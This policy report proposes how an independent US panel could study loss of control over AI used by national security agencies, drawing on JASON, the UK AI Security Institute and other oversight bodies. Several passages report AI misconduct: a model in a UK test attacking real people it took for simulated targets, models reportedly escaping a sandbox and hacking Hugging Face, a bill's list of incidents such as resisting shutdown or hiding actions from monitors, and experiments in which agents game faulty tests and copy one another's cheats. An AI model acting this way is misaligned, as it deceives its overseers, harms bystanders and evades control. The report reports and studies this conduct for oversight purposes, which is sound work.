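GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89 percent of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved better on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also said that its targets were simulated, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

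The institute could not establish the deeper cause. Its researchers suspect that training had favored finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this. An American panel would have the same problem if it received only a model and its logs. The panel's agreements with developers should also cover training records, at least for serious incidents.

### Who saw the evidence

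Both organizations worked from the same transcripts. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full versions, while a larger group saw copies without the sensitive details. They discussed their findings with each other but published separate reports. The institute removed the names of the maintainer, other users and the project from its published excerpts, as well as the code name of the simulated network. This protects people who never agreed to take part in the test, and readers can still follow the argument.

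This arrangement dealt reasonably well with two conflicts of interest. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the institute was judging its own test. Each had a reason to dwell on the other's mistakes, and both still published embarrassing findings about themselves. The institute was also giving the transcripts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. (Anthropic's own agreement with METR, signed in September, covered other incidents.)

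The case was easier than most that an American panel would face. The attack happened on a public website, and the institute had to notify GitHub and the affected users. An outside programmer had already spotted the attack, but on a classified network there might be no outsider to do so.

### Access that can disappear

The institute has little control over its access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the government, according to the Financial Times report that Ticong cites. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The timing looked bad because the institute had disclosed the behavior of Mythos 5 only a month earlier, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic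 was retaliating.

A second report that month suggests another explanation. When Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on September 22, the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this account to Politico and quotes a senior American official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the official is right, the same policy could have applied to Mythos 5.1.

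The institute got both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in time to include them in its October investigation, but it had lost the chance to find faults before release, when the developer can fix them most easily. An American body would not face a foreign government's veto, but a developer could still refuse it access. The White House can tell companies to keep a model from British testers, so it could presumably also tell them to keep one from an American panel it found inconvenient.

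British critics saw early that relying on developers to grant access voluntarily was a weakness. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern at reports that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, and wanted the government to name any that refused. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has argued for legal powers to obtain access. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised legislation that would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run directly. Two years later the institute was still part of the department Kyle had led.

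Developers have shown the institute unfinished models and internal security information partly because it is a research partner and not a regulator. If it had legal powers to punish them, they might give it only what the law required. A legal right of access without any power to punish developers or block a release would probably keep most of the cooperation, and it would suit an advisory body for the same reason.

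### What an advisory body could copy

An advisory body of academics who gave a few weeks a year could not do the institute's laboratory work. The October investigation took nearly three months and required repeated simulations of long tasks on many models. The academics could have suggested experiments and checked the conclusions if a host such as CAISI or a national laboratory had run the simulations.

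An American panel could more easily copy the institute's freedom to choose topics. The institute didn't need a customer to commission a study before it could begin examining whether models sabotage safety research or recognize when they are being tested. The panel would need some money of its own to do the same.

The July test also shows why a body like the institute could benefit from outside advisers. Its staff understood the models well but still relied on an assumption about internet access that was no longer safe. A panel that reviewed the test plans every few months could have asked what would happen if an agent used its skills against a bystander. The advisers would have needed only the plans, the institute's earlier findings on cheating, and the right to send the director the question in writing.

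## Who would set its agenda, and could it raise questions nobody asked?

Unlike the UK AI Security Institute, a cleared American panel would normally have to wait for an agency to commission each study. Agencies would therefore set its agenda, and they might never ask it to study loss of control.

### Why nobody might ask

Several offices each handle part of the problem. The NSA's AI Security Center deals mainly with theft and sabotage, the Pentagon's assessment team with widely used models, and CAISI with dangerous capabilities. NSPM-11 makes each agency responsible for controlling its own systems. But no public document seems to make any office responsible for noticing if one model misbehaves in similar ways at several agencies. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee must consider whether humans can override advanced systems, but it expires at the end of 2027.

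Managers also have little incentive to commission studies. Suppose the manager of a military planning system wonders whether its AI agents could resist a shutdown order. The study would come out of the manager's budget, and the system would go ahead as planned unless the advisers found a fault, in which case the manager would have to explain a delay. Much of the benefit would go to other agencies that use the same model. A conscientious manager might pay for the study anyway, but it would be unwise to count on it.

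Few agencies want to commission JASON studies, though paperwork is not the obstacle. Any agency can commission one by adding a task order to the manager's main contract, according to an explanation of the contract that the Federation of American Scientists published. When Congress rescued JASON in 2020, the Federation observed that demand for such independent evaluations was limited.

### What JASON said about AI in 2017

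In 2017, JASON considered the long-term risks of AI as a side issue in a study for the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had asked for advice on AI research. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* recommended that the Pentagon invest in the fastest-moving areas of AI, develop a discipline of AI engineering and save operational data for research. JASON advised that the Pentagon's spending on AGI "should be modest" because that field was not advancing quickly.

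JASON mostly set long-term risk aside. According to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, the group wrote that fears of an existential threat came from "dire predictions about one small area of research within AI", AGI. That claim was about the state of research in 2017 and was weaker than the article's headline. Many experts would have agreed with it then, but it describes the field poorly now, because the models that agencies put on secret networks are general-purpose systems. The members also had limited information, since all their briefings were unclassified, most came from academics, and none covered the Pentagon's own development programs.

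JASON was more perceptive about a nearer problem, the difficulty of validating deep neural networks. It described these systems as "almost unknowably intricate", with failures that people had little intuition for, according to a summary of the study by the Federation of American Scientists. JASON called the difficulty of validating them a "serious issue" for military use, and alignment researchers now worry about much the same thing. But JASON depended on a sponsor, so it could not return to the subject on its own initiative when the technology changed.

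### Four members who chose their own question

JASON had more freedom in the 1960s. In the spring of 1966, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time" in Vietnam, which appalled him and three other members. Weinberg recalled in *What is JASON?* that he and some colleagues objected at once, without careful analysis, "so we decided to do the analysis".

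The resulting report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), took three person-months of work, about three weeks for each author. It found few targets that suited nuclear weapons. For example, bombs could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but the enemy could reopen most trails in about a month, and a second strike would do much less because the trees were already down. A fully nuclear version of the bombing campaign against North Vietnam would have needed about 3,000 weapons a year. American troops were concentrated in 14 highly vulnerable bases, so they would suffer badly if the enemy obtained nuclear weapons and retaliated with them.

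Dyson and colleagues also criticized the existing evidence. War games at two research organizations had exaggerated the value of nuclear weapons, mainly because the simulated campaigns were so short. In them, large forces fought intense battles within a few days and made excellent targets, whereas the real enemy moved in small groups under the trees. An alignment panel would often need to make a similar criticism, that a test's results are reassuring only because the test is unlike the real situation.

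It is less clear how independently JASON chose the topic. Deitchman, who gave JASON technical support that summer, wrote in *An Insider's Account* from memory nearly 40 years later. He was unsure whether Defense Secretary Robert McNamara or one of his aides had raised the nuclear question. He remembered that the Pentagon's research agency set aside a block of money each year, officials briefed the members on current problems, and the members chose what to study. They still had to submit their topics to the department, because someone had to authorize the secret briefings. Deitchman knew of no topic that the department turned down.

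The report's effect is also unclear. Deitchman heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam when he returned to the Pentagon that fall, and thought the study had worked. But his interviewer pointed out that military planners looked at nuclear options again in February 1968, during the siege of Khe Sanh. Weinberg never learned whether the report made any difference, or whether anyone had seriously intended to use the weapons.

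The case shows that outsiders can start a useful secret study of their own without spending much. It also shows how much they relied on the department's goodwill, as the members already had money and a Secretary willing to hear from them. The 2026 notice for JASON's next management contract, as summarized by HigherGov, refers only to "government-sponsored research topics".

### Five grades of freedom

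The weakest power the body could have over its agenda is to suggest topics. Members of a committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act can already do this, although a federal officer normally controls the agenda. Suggestions work well when the host is curious, but the host can turn down an awkward question without giving a reason, and nobody outside would know the members had raised it.

Reserving a share of study time for members' own questions would give them somewhat more freedom. For example, a panel that met for four weeks a year could keep one week for this purpose. No current advisory body seems to have such a share written into its law. JASON's block funding in the 1960s was similar but gave members more freedom, because they chose all the summer's topics. Reserved time would not guarantee access to unpublished evidence, so the panel might spend its week reading published papers.

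An advisory body's authority to start its own studies is stronger if it has a secure legal basis. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which has up to 15 experts, advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on the safety of nuclear reactors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Panels, Boards, and Committees*, the committee "on its own initiative, may conduct reviews of specific generic matters" or particular safety issues. But that provision is in a regulation, while the statute, the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, tells the committee to review studies and license applications "referred to it".

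That difference became important in May 2025, when Executive Order 14300 (White House, 2025) directed the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to "the minimum necessary" to meet its statutory obligations. An earlier NRC web page had listed starting reviews among the committee's four main purposes. By March 2026, the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* listed as minimum functions only reviews of new reactors and proposed safety standards, and anything else the commission referred to the committee. In July 2026 the regulation still allowed the committee to start reviews, but the committee may have little chance to do so. Congress should therefore put an alignment panel's right to start studies in the statute.

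By law, federal inspectors general decide which audits and investigations to carry out in their agencies. The Secretary of Defense can stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's work on national security grounds, but must explain the decision to Congress. An inspector general could ask why an office ignored warnings about a model, but would probably need outside help to judge whether the warnings were right.

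The next grade is a duty to review certain events, so that neither the panel nor its host can choose whether to review them. Congress requires the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to investigate events at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites that the board believes have harmed or may harm public health and safety. Such a duty protects members from accusations of seeking conflict, because the law requires them to investigate.

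The strongest grade adds a right to records, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members, has. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the board "shall continually review" what the executive branch does against terrorism, so it needs no request. When it decides it needs information, it may see "all relevant records" of any executive agency, including classified ones, as far as other law permits. If an official unreasonably refuses, the board reports this to the head of the agency, who must ensure that the board gets access. The board can also ask the Attorney General to subpoena people outside the federal government, such as a company's staff. If the Attorney General declines, the two judiciary committees in Congress must be told.

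This right would suit an alignment panel well, because the board rather than the agency judges what is necessary. However, the U.S. Code does not give the board access to information about covert action, the secret operations that a President authorizes to influence events abroad. Congress also made the board an agency rather than an advisory committee, with members whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. The board can do little with its legal powers without enough members, and it lost its quorum when President Trump removed three of them in January 2025.

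### Which events should oblige a review?

A bill from July 2026 contains a useful list. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed-off research environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines four such incidents:

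- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- A model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

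Under the bill, developers would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The bill does not provide for a panel of outside experts, but the same four kinds of incident could also require such a panel to start work. Three of the four do not require anyone to have been harmed, which is sensible because a model that evades its monitor once may do so again with worse results.

The definitions would need some changes because they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means a controlled attempt to find a system's faults. The exclusion spares developers from reporting every failed test, but a lawyer could argue that it covers an agent that leaves its test and attacks a real company. An agent did this in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, and perhaps in the OpenAI incident that prompted the bill. An alignment panel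 should review any test in which a model affects people or systems outside the test.

The bill also focuses on companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. An Army unit running a model on its own secret network is not such a company, so the agency should have to report incidents in secret deployments. The U.S. House text requires a developer to preserve a model's weights and operating data once the Secretary issues an order, but some of the evidence could be gone by then. Agencies should have to preserve it as soon as they learn of an incident.

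CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) reported in August that Lieu wanted the bill passed by the end of the year. The bill was still in committee late that month, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Even if the bill fails, Congress could use the list of events in another law.

### A draft clause

Nobody seems to have published a self-tasking clause for an alignment panel. The following draft borrows from the bodies above and from the AI Kill Switch Act:

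Under one proposed design, the panel may study, without a request from any agency, whether AI systems that national security agencies use or plan to use do what their users intend and stay under human control. It must keep at least a quarter of its study time for questions its members choose by majority vote. An agency must notify the panel within 15 days of learning that an AI system it operates or tests has resisted shutdown, hidden its actions from a monitor, or seriously exceeded its authority, and must preserve the model and its logs. Within 30 days of the notice, the panel must begin a review or record its reasons for not doing so. A written study plan approved by the panel counts as an assignment under the need-to-know rule, and agencies must give cleared members the records the panel judges necessary. An agency head who refuses access must give the reasons in writing within 15 days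 and send a copy to the congressional committees that oversee the agency. A study the panel starts must end within one year unless two-thirds of the members vote to extend it.

The quarter in the second paragraph is a guess at what sponsors would tolerate. The panel may decline a review under the third paragraph because agencies may report many small incidents, and a dozen part-time members could not investigate them all. The fourth and fifth paragraphs adapt the access terms suggested for a panel at CAISI.

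### A trial question: does cheating spread between agents?

Agencies can increasingly use teams of AI agents that read and build on one another's work. No single office has much reason to pay to find out whether the other agents will copy one that cheats, particularly if its own agents' work seems fine.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is good public evidence to start from. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognized the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

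In the first experiment, agents worked alone and 7 percent cheated. In another experiment, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which a program marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A third of the team members cheated while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

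Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82 percent when it did.

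In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating did not always carry over to new problems. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

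These results are a strong reason to check real deployments for cheating, but weak evidence of how often it happens there. All the tasks involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about 80 percent of the agents used a single OpenAI model. The one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

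Under the draft clause, a member might propose the question, a majority vote for it, and the panel write a plan. A national laboratory would then repeat the main experiments with the models that agencies use, replacing the programming problems with supply schedules that contain one impossible requirement. The study needs no secret data and could take a few weeks. The panel could already pass on two of Vaid's suggestions, which are to mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests and to make sure that warnings reach the team before then.

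### Where need-to-know stops the study

The next step is to find out whether cheating spreads among agents on secret networks, and the panel would have trouble doing this. Suppose the Navy uses a team of agents to schedule ship repairs, and an intelligence agency uses another team to write software for processing intercepted messages. The two teams share a code library. The panel asks both agencies for the code each agent submitted, the test results and a record of which agents read which files.

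Without the clause, either agency could refuse on need-to-know grounds. Higher clearances would not prevent this, even those for tightly restricted special access programs. JASON's manager already has to handle such programs, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). The clause's fourth paragraph removes the need-to-know objection by treating the approved plan as an assignment.

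Even if the panel knew about both programs, the intelligence agency might offer to show its files to only two members, on condition that they not discuss them with the members who read the Navy's. This would be an acceptable compromise for many studies, since each pair could examine one system and report on it separately.

Dividing the files among members by agency would ruin this study, because the panel wants to know what passes from one agent to another. If a Navy agent copied a cheat from the shared library, the members reading the Navy's files would see the cheat but not its source, and they might conclude that the agent had come up with it independently. The members at the intelligence agency would see the original cheat but not the copy. Vaid could measure the spread only by knowing each agent's neighbors and what they had done.

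A partial solution is to remove secret details but keep the record of how the agents' work was connected. Staff at each agency could replace the names of ships and targets with random labels, and mark each submission as honest or cheating according to the panel's written rules. The panel would receive a list of which agent read whose work, when, and what it did next. At least one member should check a random sample of the originals at both agencies, because staff could easily mistake an unusual but honest solution for a cheat. If the program was too sensitive even for that, the agency head would have to refuse in writing, so Congress would at least know that the question had not been answered.

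### Drift, lost sponsors and alarmism

One objection to self-tasking is that the panel would drift. Academics who can choose some of their own studies may pick whatever interests their own field, and a question about cheating by AI agents could grow into a general theory of machine cooperation. The White House may have had a similar concern when it told the reactor safeguards committee to concentrate its licensing reviews on issues that were "truly novel or noteworthy". The draft clause limits the panel to systems that agencies use or plan to use, and gives each study a deadline. Drift would also do less harm here than in nuclear licensing, where a slow review could delay a reactor, because the panel would have no power to delay anything.

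The risk of losing sponsors is more serious. An agency that fears unwelcome questions may stop inviting the panel in, or take its questions to a more obliging adviser. Deitchman believed that JASON later argued with the Pentagon's research agency about its autonomy. Another part of the 1966 study found the data too uncertain to show whether the bombing strategy was working. Deitchman remembered John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, complaining that the members had failed to prove he had a winning strategy.

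The panel could reduce the friction by telling an agency about a study in advance and letting it correct factual errors. Agencies would also benefit from self-tasking, since a study of cheating by AI agents would help every office that uses them and no single office would have to pay for it. But some sponsors would probably leave anyway, so the reserved quarter would need money that they could not withdraw. There seems to be no systematic evidence on how many sponsors a panel loses by choosing its own topics.

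Critics could also say that people who volunteer to study loss of control already expect to find it. The 1967 report gives this objection some support. Weinberg admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected different ones. He still considered the analysis honest. The members left out ethics so that nobody would doubt their impartiality, and kept to military claims that other experts could check. They called nearly all their conclusions tentative and asked professionals to investigate further.

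A modern panel can use safeguards beyond its members' honesty. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the method, the main measure of success and a range of predicted results, so that nobody could change them afterward to fit a preferred conclusion. The panel could do the same, and could ask a member who doubts the danger to help design the test. It should also publish its internal disagreements, at least to its cleared readers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board must already include minority views in its reports to Congress.

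Outside experts can also err in the other direction, as JASON's 2017 advice on AGI suggests. If JASON's members had written down what kind of progress would change their minds, and had reserved some time for studies they chose themselves, they would have known when to revisit that advice.

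## How could money and reporting lines protect it?

A sponsor that dislikes a panel's advice can end its contract, leave it out of the budget, pick more agreeable members or keep its reports from other readers. JASON has faced some version of each since 2002. Rules about who pays an alignment panel, who receives its reports and who can dismiss its members could protect it better from the start. They would work fairly well against an unhappy agency, but much less well against an unhappy President.

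### How JASON nearly closed

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which then oversaw JASON, wanted to appoint three new members. JASON, which had always chosen its own members, refused. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, recounts that the Pentagon then moved JASON's funding to its research and engineering office.

In 2019 that office tried to drop the group. The office had invited bids for a new management contract and planned to announce the winner in mid-March, an official told the Federation of American Scientists. On March 28, days before the old contract expired, it cancelled the competition and offered to buy a single study. A spokesperson told Defense News that the office now needed only one study and that the change made "the most economic sense".

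Other agencies suffered too, because they ordered their JASON studies through the Pentagon's contract. NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, was considering three studies of the stockpile, and the National Science Foundation had just asked about one on research security. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), NNSA's head offered the group an eight-month, $5 million contract in late April. Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year* reports that NNSA later extended it for up to a year while the Pentagon worked to restore the old arrangement.

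Congress then told the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON, and expected the office for acquisition and sustainment to take over managing it. The Federation of American Scientists had argued that forcing an indifferent office to remain the sponsor would be pointless. Even so, the federation reported that the department requested no money for JASON in fiscal 2021, and that the House added $3 million for its overhead costs.

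Nobody has shown that the Pentagon was punishing JASON for its advice. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists suspected that the group's disagreements with government policy had played a part. A former intelligence official told Defense News that there was probably no sinister motive, and that the one JASON study they had come across "didn't really represent reality". A sponsor can nearly always give a budgetary reason for dropping its advisers, so a panel's protection should not depend on proving the sponsor's motive.

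### Where JASON stood in late 2026

MITRE's latest contract to manage JASON dates from 2021, when MITRE was the only bidder. The contract had a ceiling of about $47 million, but by March 2026 the orders under it were worth $52.3 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*. By then the Pentagon had announced that it needed to raise the ceiling (GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program*, 2026) and had moved the last date for new orders from March 31 to August 27.

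The Pentagon does not seem to have published notice of a successor contract, and it is unclear whether it extended MITRE's contract again. The group has probably not closed. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) describes a separate order for program management, worth up to $7.0 million, that runs until February 28, 2027. That should keep the administrators in place, but agencies would still need an active contract to order new studies. In 2019 a similar order outlasted the main contract by only a month.

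This looks more like slow purchasing than hostility, since a department that wanted to get rid of JASON probably would not have raised its contract ceiling. A gap between contracts can still stop new work for months.

The Pentagon's plan to accept only research centers as managers would guard against a manager with commercial interests. It would do little to protect a panel of professors from its sponsor, because a center with hundreds of millions of dollars of other work for the Pentagon would probably not risk that work to defend them.

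### Four sponsors instead of one

Suppose an alignment panel costs $8 million a year and four agencies pay $2 million each. If one agency leaves, the panel loses a quarter of its budget, whereas a panel with a single sponsor would lose all of it. The other three agencies could fill the gap by each paying a third more.

Losing a quarter of its funding could reduce the panel's work by more than a quarter, because secure rooms, computers and administrators cost about the same however many studies it does. If these fixed costs take $4 million of an $8 million budget, losing a sponsor's $2 million cuts the money for studies from $4 million to $2 million, and the panel can afford only half as many.

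Suppose that each sponsor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. A panel with one sponsor then has a 10 percent chance of closing that year. A panel with four has a 34 percent chance of losing at least one sponsor, and with it part of its funding, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all four and closing.

That calculation fails because it assumes that the sponsors decide separately. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department all answer to the President. Even a 1 percent chance that the White House would tell all four sponsors to stop paying would be 100 times the chance of four separate departures. Adding a fifth or sixth agency would not reduce that risk.

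JASON also shows that having several sponsors is not enough if they all rely on one contract. At least two of the panel's sponsors should hold contracts that other agencies can use, so that studies can move between contracts within days. Sponsors could also promise a year's notice before leaving. The government can normally end federal contracts at its convenience, so Congress would do better to put the notice period in a statute.

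### Money the host cannot redirect

A separate budget line would set aside money that the host could spend only on the panel. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee has no such line. The House's $3 million for JASON was closer to the right model, but it came through an authorization act, which only permits spending. The money itself has to come from an appropriations act.

The line should cover the fixed costs and the studies that members choose themselves, while sponsors pay for the studies they request. In the example above, Congress might supply $5 million and the four agencies $750,000 each. If one agency left, the panel would lose less than a tenth of its budget, and the rooms would stay open even if all four left.

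Congress could also fund the panel for three years at a time. If funding were annual, a panel that criticized a popular program in the spring could face a cut that autumn. With three-year funding, anger would usually have time to fade, and people might know by then whether the criticism was right.

A long contract protects an advisory body less well than committed funds do. When the Pentagon announced JASON's 2021 contract, it said it was committing no funds at the time of the award. The contract's ceiling limited what agencies could buy but didn't oblige them to buy anything, so an official who wanted to cut off JASON's funding could have stopped ordering work.

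An alignment panel whose budget is too well protected could become useless, particularly if its members kept studying models that agencies had stopped using. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon official, responded to the 2019 cancellation by asking who had given JASON its assignments and whether policymakers had found the results useful. She noted that the government has dozens of advisory bodies of very uneven value. Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to review the panel before each three-year renewal and to interview the officials who received its reports.

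### Reports that go to Congress on the same day

A sponsor can easily suppress a report that no one else has. In 2019 DARPA refused, on appeal, to release an unclassified 2016 JASON report called "Counterspace", according to the Federation of American Scientists. DARPA said the report was part of its internal deliberations and contained information under arms export controls. The export controls may have been a sound reason to withhold it, but an agency could describe nearly any advice it receives as part of its internal deliberations.

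Congress's defense and intelligence committees can receive secrets, so a panel's findings can reach them without public release. The panel's statute could require it to send every final report to those committees on the same day it sends the report to the host. The host would get the draft 30 days earlier to correct mistakes and mark classified passages. After 30 days, the panel would send the report even if the host had not finished. Without a deadline, an agency could keep a report under review until the model it concerned was obsolete.

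Automatic delivery to Congress might lead agencies to ask the panel fewer questions. An Army program manager who suspects that a planning agent is hiding its errors, for example, may want a private opinion before telling anyone else. One compromise would be a 90-day delay before Congress received reports that agencies had requested, unless they described a present danger. Reports on questions the panel had chosen itself would go to Congress at once. The committees would also get a list of all studies under way, so that they could ask about any that never appeared.

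Presidents of both parties have objected to laws that make officials report to Congress without their superiors' approval, arguing that the President must be able to supervise those officials. The same argument could arise in a dispute over the panel's reports. The panel could win more easily if its members were outside experts under contract rather than government officials.

### Ties to AI companies

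Companies, as well as agencies, can put pressure on an advisory body. Several members of the 2018–2021 AI commission came from companies that stood to sell more AI to the government. A new lawsuit over Project Meridian concerns a more serious version of this problem. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth commissioned the project, a study of future warfare, on September 30, 2026. Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich lead it, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). Musk and Luckey both run companies that sell to the Pentagon.

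Three watchdog groups, CREW, Public Citizen and the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), sued the Department of Defense on November 2. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), they allege that Project Meridian is an advisory committee with no charter, no open meetings and nobody to argue against relying on AI in war. They want the court to halt it until it complies with the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The department says that MITRE, which also manages JASON, applies safeguards against conflicts of interest. POGO's Scott Amey replied that the department was presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service", which did not match Hegseth's memo (Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee*, 2026).

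The court's ruling could clarify how much control an agency can keep over a contractor-run panel before FACA applies, but it may not come by January 28, 2027, when the project's findings are due.

FACA would give an alignment panel balance but would not keep company money out, so the panel would need rules of its own. Members who become special government employees fall under the criminal law that bars officials from matters affecting their own finances. A contractor's experts generally do not, and the contract would have to fill the gap. Nobody seems to have published such rules for an alignment panel, but they might look like this:

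- Voting members may not work for a frontier AI developer, consult for one or own its shares.
- A former employee waits a year before voting, and never reviews a model that he or she helped to build.
- A professor whose laboratory takes a developer's money reports the amount and sits out studies of that company and its direct rivals.
- Members may not take a job with a company for a year after examining its models.

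The rule about rivals is useful because a damaging report could contribute to a company losing its government contracts under NSPM-11, which would give a member with a grant from one developer a reason to find fault with another.

These rules would exclude some of the best people, including researchers who left a company years ago with shares they cannot easily sell. A waiver could let them in, but it would also let the host agency quietly choose the members by excusing its friends' investments and enforcing the rules against its critics. An ethics officer outside the agency should decide on waivers, and the congressional committees should get a copy of each one.

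### Can the President fire the members?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows that a fixed term may offer little protection against dismissal. Its members serve for six years, and Travis LeBlanc's term ran until 2028. In January 2025 the White House emailed LeBlanc and another Democrat, Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, it dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). A third Democrat also lost their seat, which left the board with one active member.

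LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate them. The board's statute does not expressly protect members from being fired by a President (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025), but Walton inferred such protection from the board's design as a nonpartisan group of experts. Without it, he wrote, the members would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*).

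On July 1 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit suspended Walton's order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The Justice Department had argued that Congress gave the members no clear protection. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

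That case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 for the President. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people who exercise the President's power must be removable at will, because otherwise voters cannot hold the President responsible for what those people do. The Court also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected members of independent agencies.

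Unlike an alignment panel, the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power. He cited an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. He wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, but it "may not foist those agencies upon the President". The Court expressly declined to rule on officials who were not before it.

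Congress could therefore try to protect the members of a panel that only studied AI systems and reported to lawmakers. It should do so explicitly, since the privacy board's members had to rely on an inference that they were protected. The members' claim to protection would weaken as the panel became more useful to agencies. If members advised the NSA director on which models to deploy and could demand the Army's logs, a court might well regard them as the President's subordinates.

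On the same day, the Court blocked the President from removing a governor of the Federal Reserve. That ruling would be little help to a new AI panel, which would lack the history behind the Reserve's possible special status. In the FTC case, Roberts linked that status to the first national banks, which had influenced monetary policy without full presidential control.

Congress would risk little by including a removal rule, because when the Court has struck one down, it has usually left the rest of the statute in force. The panel's budget, access to records and duty to report would probably survive, especially if Congress said in the law that it wanted them to.

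### What would survive a hostile President

A President can sideline cleared advisers without firing them, by having their clearances withdrawn. Members would keep their titles and salaries but could no longer read classified files. Fixed terms and protection against removal would not prevent this, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions.

Moving the panel into the legislative branch would prevent the President from dismissing its members. It would not guarantee them access to files, because the agencies would still hold them. Congress could also withdraw its support, as it did when it closed its own Office of Technology Assessment after Republicans won control in 1994.

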